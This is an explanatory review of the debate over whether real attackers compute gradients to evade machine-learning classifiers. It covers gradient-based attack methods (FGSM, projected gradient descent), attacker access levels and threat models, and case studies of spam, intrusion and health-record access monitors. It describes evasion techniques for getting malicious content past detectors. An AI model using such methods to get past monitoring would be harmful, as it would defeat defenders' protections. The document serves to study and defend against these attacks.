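# Do Real Attackers Compute Gradients? The Gradient-Access Assumption in Machine-Learning Security

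## Gradients, adversarial examples and attacker access

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. The best-known attacks alter an input so that a model gets it wrong. A spam filter might let an altered email through, a virus scanner might pass a malicious program as harmless, or an image-recognition model might label a photograph as something else. In its taxonomy of such attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations against spam filters back to 2004. It reports that in 2013 two groups independently used a model's gradients to work out which changes to an input would do the most damage, a method that has shaped much of the research since.

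Computing a gradient normally requires a copy of the model, and much of the literature assumes the attacker has one. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by academics and industry security staff, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) objected that people who attack working services use far simpler methods. Judging that objection requires some understanding of what a gradient is, how much it helps an attacker, and what the attacker needs to compute one.

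### The gradient

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns a label. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the count of each word in an email. The behaviour of *f* depends on a set of parameters, θ. A large neural network can have billions of them. Training sets their values using a measure of error called the loss, L(θ, *x*, *y*), which is small when the model gives the correct label *y* a high probability and large when it does not. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts θ to reduce the loss on examples whose correct labels are known.

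An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and asks how the loss would change if each feature of the input moved slightly. The answer is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(θ, *x*, *y*), which has one entry per feature. An entry is positive if raising the feature would raise the loss and negative if lowering it would, and its size gives the rate of change.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that backpropagation, the procedure that training software already uses, computes the gradient efficiently. But backpropagation works backwards through the model's internal calculations, so whoever runs it needs those calculations. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats knowledge of the architecture and the parameters as the precondition for an exact gradient.

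### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematisation of knowledge"), give the definition that most work on images follows. Let *c*(*x*) be the true label of *x*, and let δ be the change that the attacker adds. Then *x* + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), while c(x + δ) = c(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The model's answer is wrong, the true label stays the same, and the change to the input is no larger than a budget ε. The bars stand for a measure of size, commonly the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. With that norm, ε = 0.1 means no feature may change by more than 0.1. A targeted attack has a stricter condition because the model must give the particular wrong label the attacker wants.

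The condition on the true label matters because if the alteration turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7, a model that answers "7" is correct. Researchers working on images mostly keep ε small and assume that the label stays the same. This shortcut suits security problems poorly. A malicious program must still run and network traffic must still be valid, so, according to NIST, attacks designed for images do not carry over directly to such data. A scammer may not mind changing a web page a great deal, provided that victims still fall for it.

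Finding δ is an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that became standard: among all changes in an allowed set S, find the one that makes L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) as large as possible. The simplest approach is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, which takes one step:

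x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here *x*′ is the altered input, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is 0). Each feature with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In their best-known demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

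One step is crude, because the gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of *x* and may point elsewhere a short distance away. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here *xᵗ* is the input after *t* steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves the input back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step would take it outside the allowed set around the original *x*. The method is called "descent" even though it raises the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. Attackers usually start from a random point in that set and may repeat the run from other starting points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients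 alone would do much better. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still describes the one-step method as the most widely used test in the literature, while acknowledging that projected gradient descent is substantially stronger.

### What a gradient is worth

A small calculation illustrates the advantage. Suppose a spam filter computes a score by multiplying each of 1,000 features by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, changing one feature shifts the score by at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is very little.

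For a linear score like this one, the gradient is the list of weights. An attacker who has it knows which way to push each feature, so the 1,000 small shifts add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. An attacker without it, who picks each direction at random, gets about half of them wrong, and most of the shifts cancel. The total shift is zero on average, and its typical size is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. If a message sits 0.5 above the threshold for spam, the first attacker easily gets it through and the second has practically no chance. To match the first attacker's shift, a typical random change would have to be about 32 times larger, moving each feature by more than 3 instead of 0.1.

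The gap between the aligned and random shifts widens with the number of features, because the aligned shift grows in proportion to that number and the random shift only in proportion to its square root. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 features, so with weights of equal size the aligned shift would be nearly 400 times the random one.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed the same effect on a real model, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the images before the attack and 99% after it, with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave in a largely linear way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) weakens that explanation. It measured how networks behave along the direction that the sign method picks and found more non-linearity there than along random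 directions. The arithmetic above is therefore a guide to the value of knowing the direction, but it does not explain why networks fail.

It also compares only two extremes, an attacker who knows every weight and one who knows nothing and gets a single try. Most real situations lie somewhere between them.

### Levels of access

What an attacker can compute depends on what comes back from the target. The right-hand column below applies each level to the 1,000-feature filter.

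| What the attacker has | What the attacker can compute | In the linear example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameters | The exact gradient at any input, without contacting the target | No queries |
| Scores for every label | An estimate of the gradient, from how the scores move as the input changes | 1,001 queries: the original input, then one per feature |
| The predicted label only | Which side of the decision boundary an input lies on and, by probing close to the boundary, a rougher estimate of the gradient | A dozen or so queries to find the boundary, then about 1,000 |
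| Delayed or indirect feedback | A guess at whether an earlier attempt worked | About 1,000 separate waits, with unreliable answers |
| Nothing | Nothing about the target itself; at most the gradient of some other model | No route to the weights |

The query counts understate how many queries an attacker would need against a neural network. A linear filter has the same gradient everywhere, so one round of probing is enough to estimate it, whereas a neural network's gradient changes from point to point and the attacker has to keep re-estimating it. Much of the work on query attacks, which search for an adversarial example by repeatedly testing inputs on the target, has tried to reduce the number of queries. In the bottom row, the attacker can still build or download a surrogate model, attack it using its gradients, and hope that the result transfers to the target.

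Commercial services often fall between the second and third rows because they return scores for only the few most likely labels. Suya and colleagues consider this the most likely situation for an attack on a deployed classifier. They surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers, all designed for attackers without access to the model's internals, and found only one designed explicitly for this situation. Even research that doesn't assume gradient access has not always based its assumptions on what services actually return.

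An attacker's knowledge of a model is also distinct from their ability to query it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude at different stages of a model's development, records the two on separate scales. The scale for access ranges from none, through a single query and a fixed number of queries, to unlimited queries. Someone trying to get a program past the malware classifier on a victim's machine may have only one attempt. If the model is on the attacker's own hardware but locked inside an encrypted enclave, they can query it as often as they like but can't read its parameters.

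### Threat models, and the system around the model

Security researchers write such assumptions down in a threat model. In the version that Apruzzese and colleagues use, it has four parts:

- **Goal:** what the attacker wants, such as getting spam into inboxes, stealing the model, or extracting private data from it.
- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows of the training data, the features and the algorithm.
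- **Capabilities:** what the attacker can do, such as choosing inputs, observing outputs, tampering with training data, or obtaining a surrogate.
- **Strategy:** how the attacker uses the knowledge and capabilities to reach the goal.

In security, evasion ordinarily means getting something malicious past a detector. That is a goal, and following the gradient is one strategy for achieving it, which requires the attacker to know a great deal. Machine-learning papers tend to conflate the two by using "evasion" for any attack that makes a trained model misclassify an input. Apruzzese and colleagues want to reserve the word for the goal, since an attacker can achieve it in many ways, some of which don't involve adversarial examples.

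Their larger complaint is that threat models usually cover only the model, which in a production system is one component among several. Other software prepares the input and may divert it before it reaches any model. A network intrusion detector, for instance, can send traffic that matches a known attack signature down a separate path. Further rules, other models or a human analyst may then act on the output. An attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about the preprocessing therefore has only limited knowledge of the system. The gradient this attacker computes is correct for the model but may be a poor guide to what the whole system will do.

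Apruzzese and colleagues therefore classify systems by what their users can see. An open system has public source code, such as the driving-assistance program OpenPilot or the language model GPT-2. A closed system is proprietary, and its users can send inputs and observe outputs but cannot inspect what happens in between. Examples are Google Translate, which anyone may use freely, and the image-recognition service Clarifai, which restricts use. Ordinary users of an invisible system cannot see even its outputs, and they may not know whether, when or why it reacted to them, or what changed as a result. One of the paper's case studies involves an invisible phishing detector. To learn whether it had flagged a page, a scammer would have to subscribe to the security company's product, visit the page, and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist.

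A system's category depends on the person trying to access it. Every system is open to its own developers, and an intrusion detector may be invisible to a company's staff but closed to the administrator who bought it. The categories also do not exactly match the levels of access. "Open" here refers to source code, while computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, and a developer can publish either without the other.

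### "White-box" and "black-box"

Most papers describe an attacker's access with just two terms. A white-box attacker can look inside the model and a black-box attacker cannot. Apruzzese and colleagues compared the definitions in papers on evasion and found no agreement beyond that.

The access that "white-box" and "black-box" attackers have varies between papers. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, give their white-box attacker "complete knowledge of the model architecture, parameters, and training data". Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, also call their setting white-box but assume that "adversaries do not have access to the training data". Co and colleagues' black-box attacker has no surrogate data and can only query the target, whereas the black-box attacker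 in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) starts with local models already trained for the same task.

Standardisation has not settled whether white-box access includes the training data. NIST includes the data when it first defines white-box attacks, but a few pages later describes the white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. Its intermediate "gray-box" category covers an attacker who knows the parameters but not the data, a setting Shan and colleagues call white-box. More recently, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) requires knowledge of only the architecture and parameters, while *Divided We Fall* (2025) adds the training data.

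The difference matters for arguments about gradients because computing the gradient at a given input requires the architecture and the parameters, but not the training data. *Divided We Fall* asserts that real adversaries cannot obtain white-box access, but its white-box attacker has more access than computing a gradient requires, so the claim could be true even if many people hold the parameters. The black-box attacker of Suya and colleagues computes gradients on local models, so the success of a "black-box" attack does not show that gradients played no part in it. Apruzzese and colleagues propose dropping the box terms and having authors specify what the attacker knows about each component. If the terms are kept, the narrow sense of white-box access, architecture plus parameters, is the relevant one for gradients, and black-box access is best reserved for an attacker who can only send inputs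 and see some form of output.

Even in the narrow sense, opinions differ on how common white-box access is, partly because authors have different systems in mind. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, holds that a real attacker has no access to a deployed detector's gradients and that such systems are not built for outsiders to query either. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, says that typically only internal teams know a model's internals, except with open-source models. *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks, points out that a company that installs its model on customers' devices also gives white-box access to any malicious customer.

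## The argument that real attackers do not compute gradients

The slogan "real attackers don't compute gradients" dates from 2022. The complaint behind it is older and at first concerned a different assumption, that attackers make only small changes to their inputs. Over the next four years, critics turned to the system around the model, and then to what an attacker can know about the model or that system.

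### Before the slogan

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers proposing defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". They found much the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker starts with an input drawn at random from the data and can change it only within the budget ε. In many of the papers, the attacker follows the gradient to search for that change.

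The group, most of them at Google, looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, but found none. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers want the stream to stay up and will tolerate the cropping. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Papers on self-driving cars often imagined an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign, but an attacker could also knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against any model.

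Gilmer and colleagues supported this with a small experiment on the defence that Mądry and colleagues had built for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under the usual rules. When the attacker could change the background freely while leaving the digit legible, the defence failed completely. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, and required a median of six queries and no access to the weights, architecture or training data.

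This critique is mainly that researchers restrict the attacker too tightly. The complaint that they assume the attacker knows too much appears only briefly, in a discussion of filters for prohibited images. A social media site might ban a user after the first prohibited image, so full knowledge of the model looks unrealistic there, and even repeated queries may be too much to assume.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, disagreed with the others on one point. They held that a defence which raises the error rate on ordinary inputs makes a system less secure, since an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until one gets through. Goodfellow replied that in security the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The gradient sign method finds errors very reliably,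 even though they make up a tiny share of all possible inputs. On this view, the gradient matters because it leads an attacker to errors that would rarely be found by chance.

Gilmer and colleagues had reasoned from scenarios, whereas *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reported attempts to attack deployed systems. The team, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, had full access to these systems, which had millions of users. They concluded that adversarial examples of the kind most often studied were not a significant concern for real deployments, and that much less sophisticated attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found lay in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

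They also reported that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. This evidence is qualitative and comes from one organisation, but it suggests that an attacker with exact gradients may still need several attempts against the whole system. A defender who notices the failed attempts can cut the attacker off.

Hyrum Anderson, then at Microsoft, described similar lessons from a red-team exercise, in which a company's own staff attack its systems to find weaknesses. The exercise suggested that conventional measures such as access control and permissions still gave machine-learning systems the most protection. The abstract of Anderson's talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021), contrasts more than 2,300 papers written in six years with a survey in which almost 90%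 of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models.

Nicholas Carlini of Google, whose own attacks had defeated many published defences, made a similar recommendation for a different, scientific reason. Carlini's 2021 slides, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, scored attacks on whether they contained new ideas, hit a real system and had a realistic threat model. Few met all three tests. Researchers had become very good at generating adversarial examples, and Carlini wanted them to move on to content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, where the attacker faces an unknown architecture, unknown preprocessing and few or no queries. Carlini's main argument was that real systems would expose the limits of existing methods, whether or not criminals were attacking those systems.

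### The seminar and the paper

In July 2022 Carlini and three other researchers ran a week-long seminar on the security of machine learning at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. The seminar's official report, *Security of Machine Learning* by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, gives the conclusions of a working group on the real world, which included Giovanni Apruzzese. The group thought that researchers had developed many effective attacks in a few areas, especially computer vision, and might be exaggerating the problem there, while paying little attention to areas more attractive to criminals, such as finance.

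It blamed incentives. Researchers who attack a commercial system without permission risk legal trouble, and getting permission can take months. The owner may update the system halfway through the experiments. Once the owner fixes the flaw, nobody can reproduce the result or try to improve on it, so such papers attract few citations. None of the four examples the group listed had reached 60 citations. On this account, researchers attack models they hold themselves because those experiments are feasible and repeatable. They need not believe that criminals hold the models too.

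According to Apruzzese and colleagues, attendees from industry repeatedly said during the week that "real attackers guess". About a week later, this remark led Apruzzese and Fabio Pierazzi to discuss on a call whether real attackers compute gradients. The paper followed in December 2022, and Apruzzese presented it in February 2023 at the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning.

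Four of its six authors worked in industry. Anderson had moved to Robust Intelligence, a company that sells security for AI systems. David Freeman was at Meta, and Savino Dambra and Kevin Roundy were at the Norton Research Group, part of the antivirus business. Apruzzese was at the University of Liechtenstein and Pierazzi at King's College London. This mix gave the paper material that earlier critiques lacked, including accounts of Facebook's spam defences and of a commercial phishing detector. Several authors therefore also worked for firms that sell or run the kinds of defence the paper discusses.

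### Four claims in one slogan

The title is a statement about what attackers do. People who repeat it often mean more than that, and at least four claims are in play:

- Attackers *cannot* compute the gradients of most deployed models.
- They *need not*, because cheaper methods work.
- They *do not*, as far as anyone has seen.
- Research that assumes they do *therefore* misjudges the threat.

Each needs its own evidence, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the next.

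"Cannot" is a claim about access. Testing it would require a representative set of deployed models and evidence of who can obtain their parameters by downloading them, stealing them or extracting them from a device. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which reviews supposedly real-world attacks, identifies two situations in which white-box attacks become a serious risk: after a breach in which data was stolen, and when the model ships to users who can reverse-engineer it. "Most" also has to be defined, because a count of models might give a different answer from a count weighted by users or by the money at stake.

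Even if the claim is true, attackers might still need gradients. If only gradient-based attacks worked, attackers without access would fail and the models would be safe. The claim also doesn't rule out gradients altogether, because an attacker who cannot obtain the target model can compute them on a surrogate.

Testing the claim that attackers need not compute gradients would require pursuing the same goal against the same production system with and without them, and recording how often each approach succeeds and how much money and labour it takes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) outlines a narrow version of this test in response to the slogan. Its hypothetical attacker follows the same search as a gradient-based attack but tries changes at random and keeps the best. This isolates the gradient's contribution to one kind of search, but doesn't measure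 how well an experienced criminal's tricks would work.

Even if low-effort methods clearly outperformed gradient attacks, we would still not know which ones attackers use. People use tools they do not need, and some attackers may already have code for a gradient attack or face one of the targets on which low-effort methods fail.

Showing that real attackers do not compute gradients requires a sample of real attacks and a way to tell how the attackers made them. The strength of the evidence depends on how often investigators can recognise a gradient-based attack. Suppose they examine 100 successful evasions, chosen at random, and recognise none as gradient-based. If they would recognise every such case, the true share is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence, but if they would recognise only one in ten, the same result is compatible with a share of nearly 30%. The sample is also limited to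 attacks that somebody noticed.

The one valid inference between the claims is that if nobody can compute a particular model's gradients, then nobody does. But this applies only to that model's exact gradients, and the claim about access is only about most models.

A study can assume an attacker who has never appeared and still correctly measure a model's accuracy under a white-box attack. That measurement does not predict how often such attacks will happen. To show that research misjudges the threat, critics would have to compare the danger that papers state or imply with the harm that follows. Research could either overstate or understate the threat. An attack that needs parameters no criminal can get makes a system look weaker than it is in practice. The digit classifier that a randomly drawn line could fool had looked stronger than it was because the standard test allowed only small changes.

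*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a recent paper on network intrusion detection, combines three separate claims in a single paragraph. It starts from the attacker's lack of access, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector, and concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit. That conclusion may well be right for intrusion detectors, but it would not apply to a model that ships on a customer's phone.

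### What the paper itself asserts

Apruzzese and colleagues claim less than their title suggests, describing access to models as often difficult but not impossible. They say that most attackers often cannot observe production models directly and that complete knowledge of a system can be hard to acquire, though it is sometimes easy, especially when the developers have published the system.

They are most confident that attackers can often succeed without gradients. Their evidence includes phishing pages that confused a commercial detector and competitions in which entrants used expert knowledge of file formats and HTML to beat malware and phishing detectors. They limit even this claim to some systems.

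The abstract refers to "abundant real-world evidence" that attackers use simple tactics, but the body of the paper is more cautious. The authors judge that gradients are unlikely to have produced the phishing pages they examined, but say they cannot be certain, because a lucky guess and a computed change can look alike. They end the paper by conceding that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!" In the conference talk, their final answer was again that they could not prove it.

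There is good evidence that attackers used simple tactics in the cases studied, but the general claim that real attackers do not compute gradients is an inference from those cases and from the lack of known counterexamples.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" says that the papers it reviewed are all individually correct and that it is appropriate for researchers to evaluate attackers with perfect knowledge. It uses counts to support its criticism that the habits of the literature as a whole leave blind spots, and that what researchers study does not match what practitioners worry about.

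### The review of 88 papers

The authors started with all 1,549 papers published from 2019 to 2021 at what they call the top four security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security). They used session titles, paper titles and abstracts to select 131 candidates. They then dropped 43, mainly work on federated learning (in which many devices train a model together), work on secure or efficient computation, and general analyses that proposed no attack or defence of their own. Two authors independently answered twelve questions about each of the remaining 88 papers, then met to resolve their disagreements.

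| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Main focus | 72% attacks, 28% defences |
| Type of attack | 52% evasion; the rest poisoning, model stealing or inferring who is in the training data |
| Learning method | 89% only deep learning |
| Data | 63% images; 5% malware, phishing or intrusion detection |
| Target | 20% a real system |
| Economics | 27% no mention |
| Source code | 51% public |

Some of these figures need a gloss. The attack papers include a few that propose a new detector and merely test it against evasion. "Real" is generous, since the authors also counted very popular models, such as the object detector YOLO, that have practical uses. None of the real systems was invisible in the sense of the previous section, although both the Facebook and the phishing systems were. Nearly 80% of the papers attacked a single model with no pipeline around it. (A line in the main text appears to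 put this at 20%, which contradicts the appendix.)

Research practices also changed between 2019 and 2021. The share of papers that used images fell from more than three-quarters to about half, and the share that released no code fell from 75% to 35%.

The figures support the criticism that machine-learning security research concentrated on images and neural networks and rarely involved production systems. They do not show how many of the 88 papers needed gradients, which is the number most relevant to the title.

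The authors asked whether the attacker in each paper knew the model's parameters. But many papers consider several attackers, and the published table records only the weakest, so a paper that tests both a white-box attacker and one limited to queries appears under the query attacker. The authors also chose not to infer any trend from their questions about threat models, because every paper considers a different scenario.

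The other figures don't show how many of the papers assume gradient access. A paper can study only neural networks and still attack them entirely through queries, and the use of image data doesn't indicate what access the attacker has. Only 52% of the papers, about 46, concern evasion and so bear directly on whether attackers use gradients to get past a model. In other types of attack, gradients may play a different part or none.

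The authors report that more and more attack papers limit the attacker's knowledge or the number of queries, while most defence papers assume perfect knowledge by default. A 2024 paper on attackers' knowledge, whose title also begins with *SoK*, is consistent with this. It dates the concentration on white-box attacks to 2017 and 2018 and points to the black-box threat models that came after. So part of the field had already moved away from the assumption when the slogan criticising it appeared.

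The review also leaves out the machine-learning conferences, where much of the work on gradient attacks appeared, including the paper by Mądry and colleagues. Reviewers at security conferences probably ask harder questions about realistic attackers, so the wider literature may rely on full access more than these 88 papers do, though the review can't establish whether it does.

A later count covers part of the same ground. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy, and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 to 1. Among cited papers from the same four conferences the imbalance was larger:

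| Conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |

The 88 papers give a ratio of about 2.7, so the two counts agree reasonably well despite their different methods. Zhang's sample depends on which papers the surveys cited, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues went through whole proceedings. At four leading general conferences on machine learning and AI, including NeurIPS and ICML, Zhang found slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

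Zhang did not repeat the questions about real systems, pipelines or economics, and did not count papers that need gradients. A focus on attacks is also not a reliable sign of gradient access. Of the 16 surveys, the one by Suya and colleagues has the highest ratio of attack papers to defence papers, at more than 34 to one, yet it covers only attacks made without access to the model's internals.

### The four recommendations

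Apruzzese and colleagues first recommend the wider threat models already described, which cover every component of the system. Researchers should state whether the attacker can read, change or only query each component, and whether a query returns a label, a few scores or all of them. They should also choose their terms carefully. When the team asked practitioners whether they tested their systems against "adversarial attacks", some asked whether there was any other kind.

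Threat models should also estimate the burden on both attacker and defender. More than half of the reviewed papers tried to measure it, usually by counting queries or measuring lost performance, but they often overlooked the time and expertise of the people involved.

The authors also recommend that companies and academics collaborate more. Since few companies will publish their systems, the authors suggest smaller steps such as bug bounties, staff to handle researchers' requests, and high-level diagrams of how a production system fits together. Their final recommendation is that researchers release their code in a "just culture", which expects mistakes and looks for their causes instead of someone to blame. Their example is DeepSec, a platform for evaluating attacks and defences. Its published results contained errors, and others could find some of them because the code was public.

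Researchers can accept this argument and still use gradients. One of the paper's reviewers worried that it might encourage weak defences, and distinguished a defence that holds against attackers who can only send queries from one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. The authors accepted the distinction and agreed that a defence that withstands perfect knowledge is better. They objected only to rejecting a paper because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge, when companies are likely to face that kind of attacker. They also called for better forensic methods for incidents involving machine learning, which might one day show whether an attacker had used a gradient.

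## Whether attackers can get the gradients of a deployed model

The claim that attackers cannot compute a deployed model's gradients is more plausible when the model runs on its owner's servers, behind other defences, than when the owner has published it or installed it on customers' devices.

### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook defends against a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with text that lures people into clicking a link. Researchers usually imagine a single classifier that examines the content and gives a verdict the spammer can see. At Facebook, a post has to get past four layers, the last of which classifies its content.

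The automation layer looks for scripts and bots that read or post, whether or not they are logged in. It stops anyone who tests many variants of a post in quick succession. Most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts, so the access layer checks whether whoever is posting obtained the right to post legitimately. The activity layer examines how an account interacts with other people, what mix of actions it takes, and how fast, because spammers cannot reach their goal while behaving like ordinary users. Only the application layer judges the content itself, for example as nudity or hate speech, and it contains the deep-learning models that researchers usually attack. If the other layers work well, most violations that reach this layer are small in scale and come from real people.

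The system blocks a post if any of its four layers blocks it, and the spammer sees at most the combined result. Suppose the access layer has classified the account as fake. No change to the image will help, but the spammer can't tell this failure from one caused by an image that is still too explicit. Even with the nudity detector's parameters, the spammer could follow a correct gradient and see no progress.

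Other features of the system make its reactions even harder to interpret. Each layer may combine deep learning, simpler models and hand-written rules. A score too low to block an account can still affect how later layers treat it. For example, the activity layer may set a lower rate limit for an account that the access layer scored as mildly suspicious. A separate component then determines whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait, so two identical posts can get different responses.

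Apruzzese and colleagues' description explains why stealing a model's parameters might gain a spammer very little. But they don't report how much spam each layer stops or how hard it would be to steal any one model's parameters. Few companies can afford defences on this scale.

### A model without its preprocessing

An attacker may also have a model's parameters but not the code that prepares its input. Let *g* be that preprocessing and *z* = *g*(*x*) the list of numbers the model receives. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original input is

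∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ ∇_z L.

Here J(*x*), the Jacobian of *g*, is a table of how much each number in *z* changes when each part of *x* changes slightly. The parameters are enough to compute ∇_z L, the direction in which the attacker wants *z* to move, but without J(*x*) the attacker does not know how to change the email, photograph or program to move *z* that way.

A system might shrink a photograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels to 224 by 224 before classifying it. If it does this by keeping one pixel from each small patch, about 50,000 of the six million pixels reach the model, and the other 99% have no effect. An attacker who knows every parameter of the model, but not which pixels the system keeps, will spend most of their effort on pixels the system throws away.

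Much preprocessing has no usable Jacobian, because steps such as counting words, looking up a sender's reputation or discarding part of a file do not respond smoothly to small changes in the input. The attacker then has to search for changes to the original email or file that shift the model's features in the desired direction, and there may not be any.

### Intrusion detectors and stale gradients

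Network intrusion detectors watch an organisation's traffic for signs of attack. They combine a hidden model with elaborate preprocessing, and their owners may retrain them often. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reviews recent attacks on such detectors and presents an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and what the attacker needs underneath. It marks as doubtful most of the steps that require knowledge of the model.

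An outsider is unlikely to learn the algorithm, features and parameters of a detector that an organisation built itself. A purchased detector may have different settings for each customer. Outsiders also cannot learn much by querying a detector, because its alerts go to the organisation's security staff and not to the sender of the traffic. Some papers assume that the attacker has enough control of the detector to collect its inputs and outputs. elShehaby and Matrawy answer that someone with that much control could simply try variations until one worked, and they think the problem is then no longer one of machine learning.

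The preprocessing is a further obstacle. An attacker sends packets, but the detector classifies features calculated from a whole exchange, such as its duration or the size of its largest packet. Following the gradient may require feature values that no traffic could produce, such as a yes-or-no flag above 1, or a longer exchange with shorter gaps between packets in both directions. Some features describe the replies of the machine under attack, which the attacker does not control. Editing packets to shift one feature also tends to shift others, not necessarily in the direction the gradient indicates. Most research on attacking these detectors nevertheless edits the features directly.

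elShehaby and Matrawy then tested what happens if the attacker somehow overcomes all of this. They gave the attacker exact gradients and let it edit the features, but assumed that preparing the attack took at least a day, during which the defender retrained the model on a mixture of old and new data. The retraining included no adversarial examples. They built three detectors of their own and attacked each with projected gradient descent and two similar methods. The table gives the detectors' accuracy under projected gradient descent.

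| Detector | No attack | Fresh gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a linear classifier) | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Fully connected neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

A single retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. But accuracy is a poor measure of evasion here, because the experiment altered harmless traffic as well as malicious traffic. With fresh gradients, the convolutional network still caught 92% of the malicious traffic, and its accuracy fell mainly because it raised false alarms. The support vector machine caught none of the malicious traffic, and the fully connected network caught half. The fully connected network caught 90% after one retraining and 86% after two, compared with essentially all of it before the attack. Gradients from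 before the retraining were therefore much less useful against this network, but attacks based on them still got some malicious traffic through.

The experiment covered three days of one public dataset, whose makers staged different kinds of attack on different days. The model may therefore have changed more overnight than it would on an ordinary company network. The attacker also did not try to account for the retraining, for instance by looking for changes that would fool several versions of the model at once.

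The same two researchers wrote *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, so their similar view of access there is not independent support. The argument about access still seems sound for a detector that an organisation builds, runs and retrains itself.

### A hospital's access monitor

Researchers sometimes assume white-box access where it is hard to see how the attacker could get it. Eykholt and colleagues examined one example in detail, *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, a 2023 USENIX conference paper. In its scenario, a nurse or doctor wants to look at a patient's record without good reason, and the hospital uses a model to find suspicious entries in its access logs. The attacker first opens other records, chosen so that the model flags neither those accesses nor the access to the patient's record.

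The attack assumes that this member of staff has white-box access to the model. The justification given is that some methods can recover information about a model by querying it. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse or doctor could query the model, since the hospital's IT staff would normally run such a monitor. Asking for access would be unusual, and so would the stream of queries that followed.

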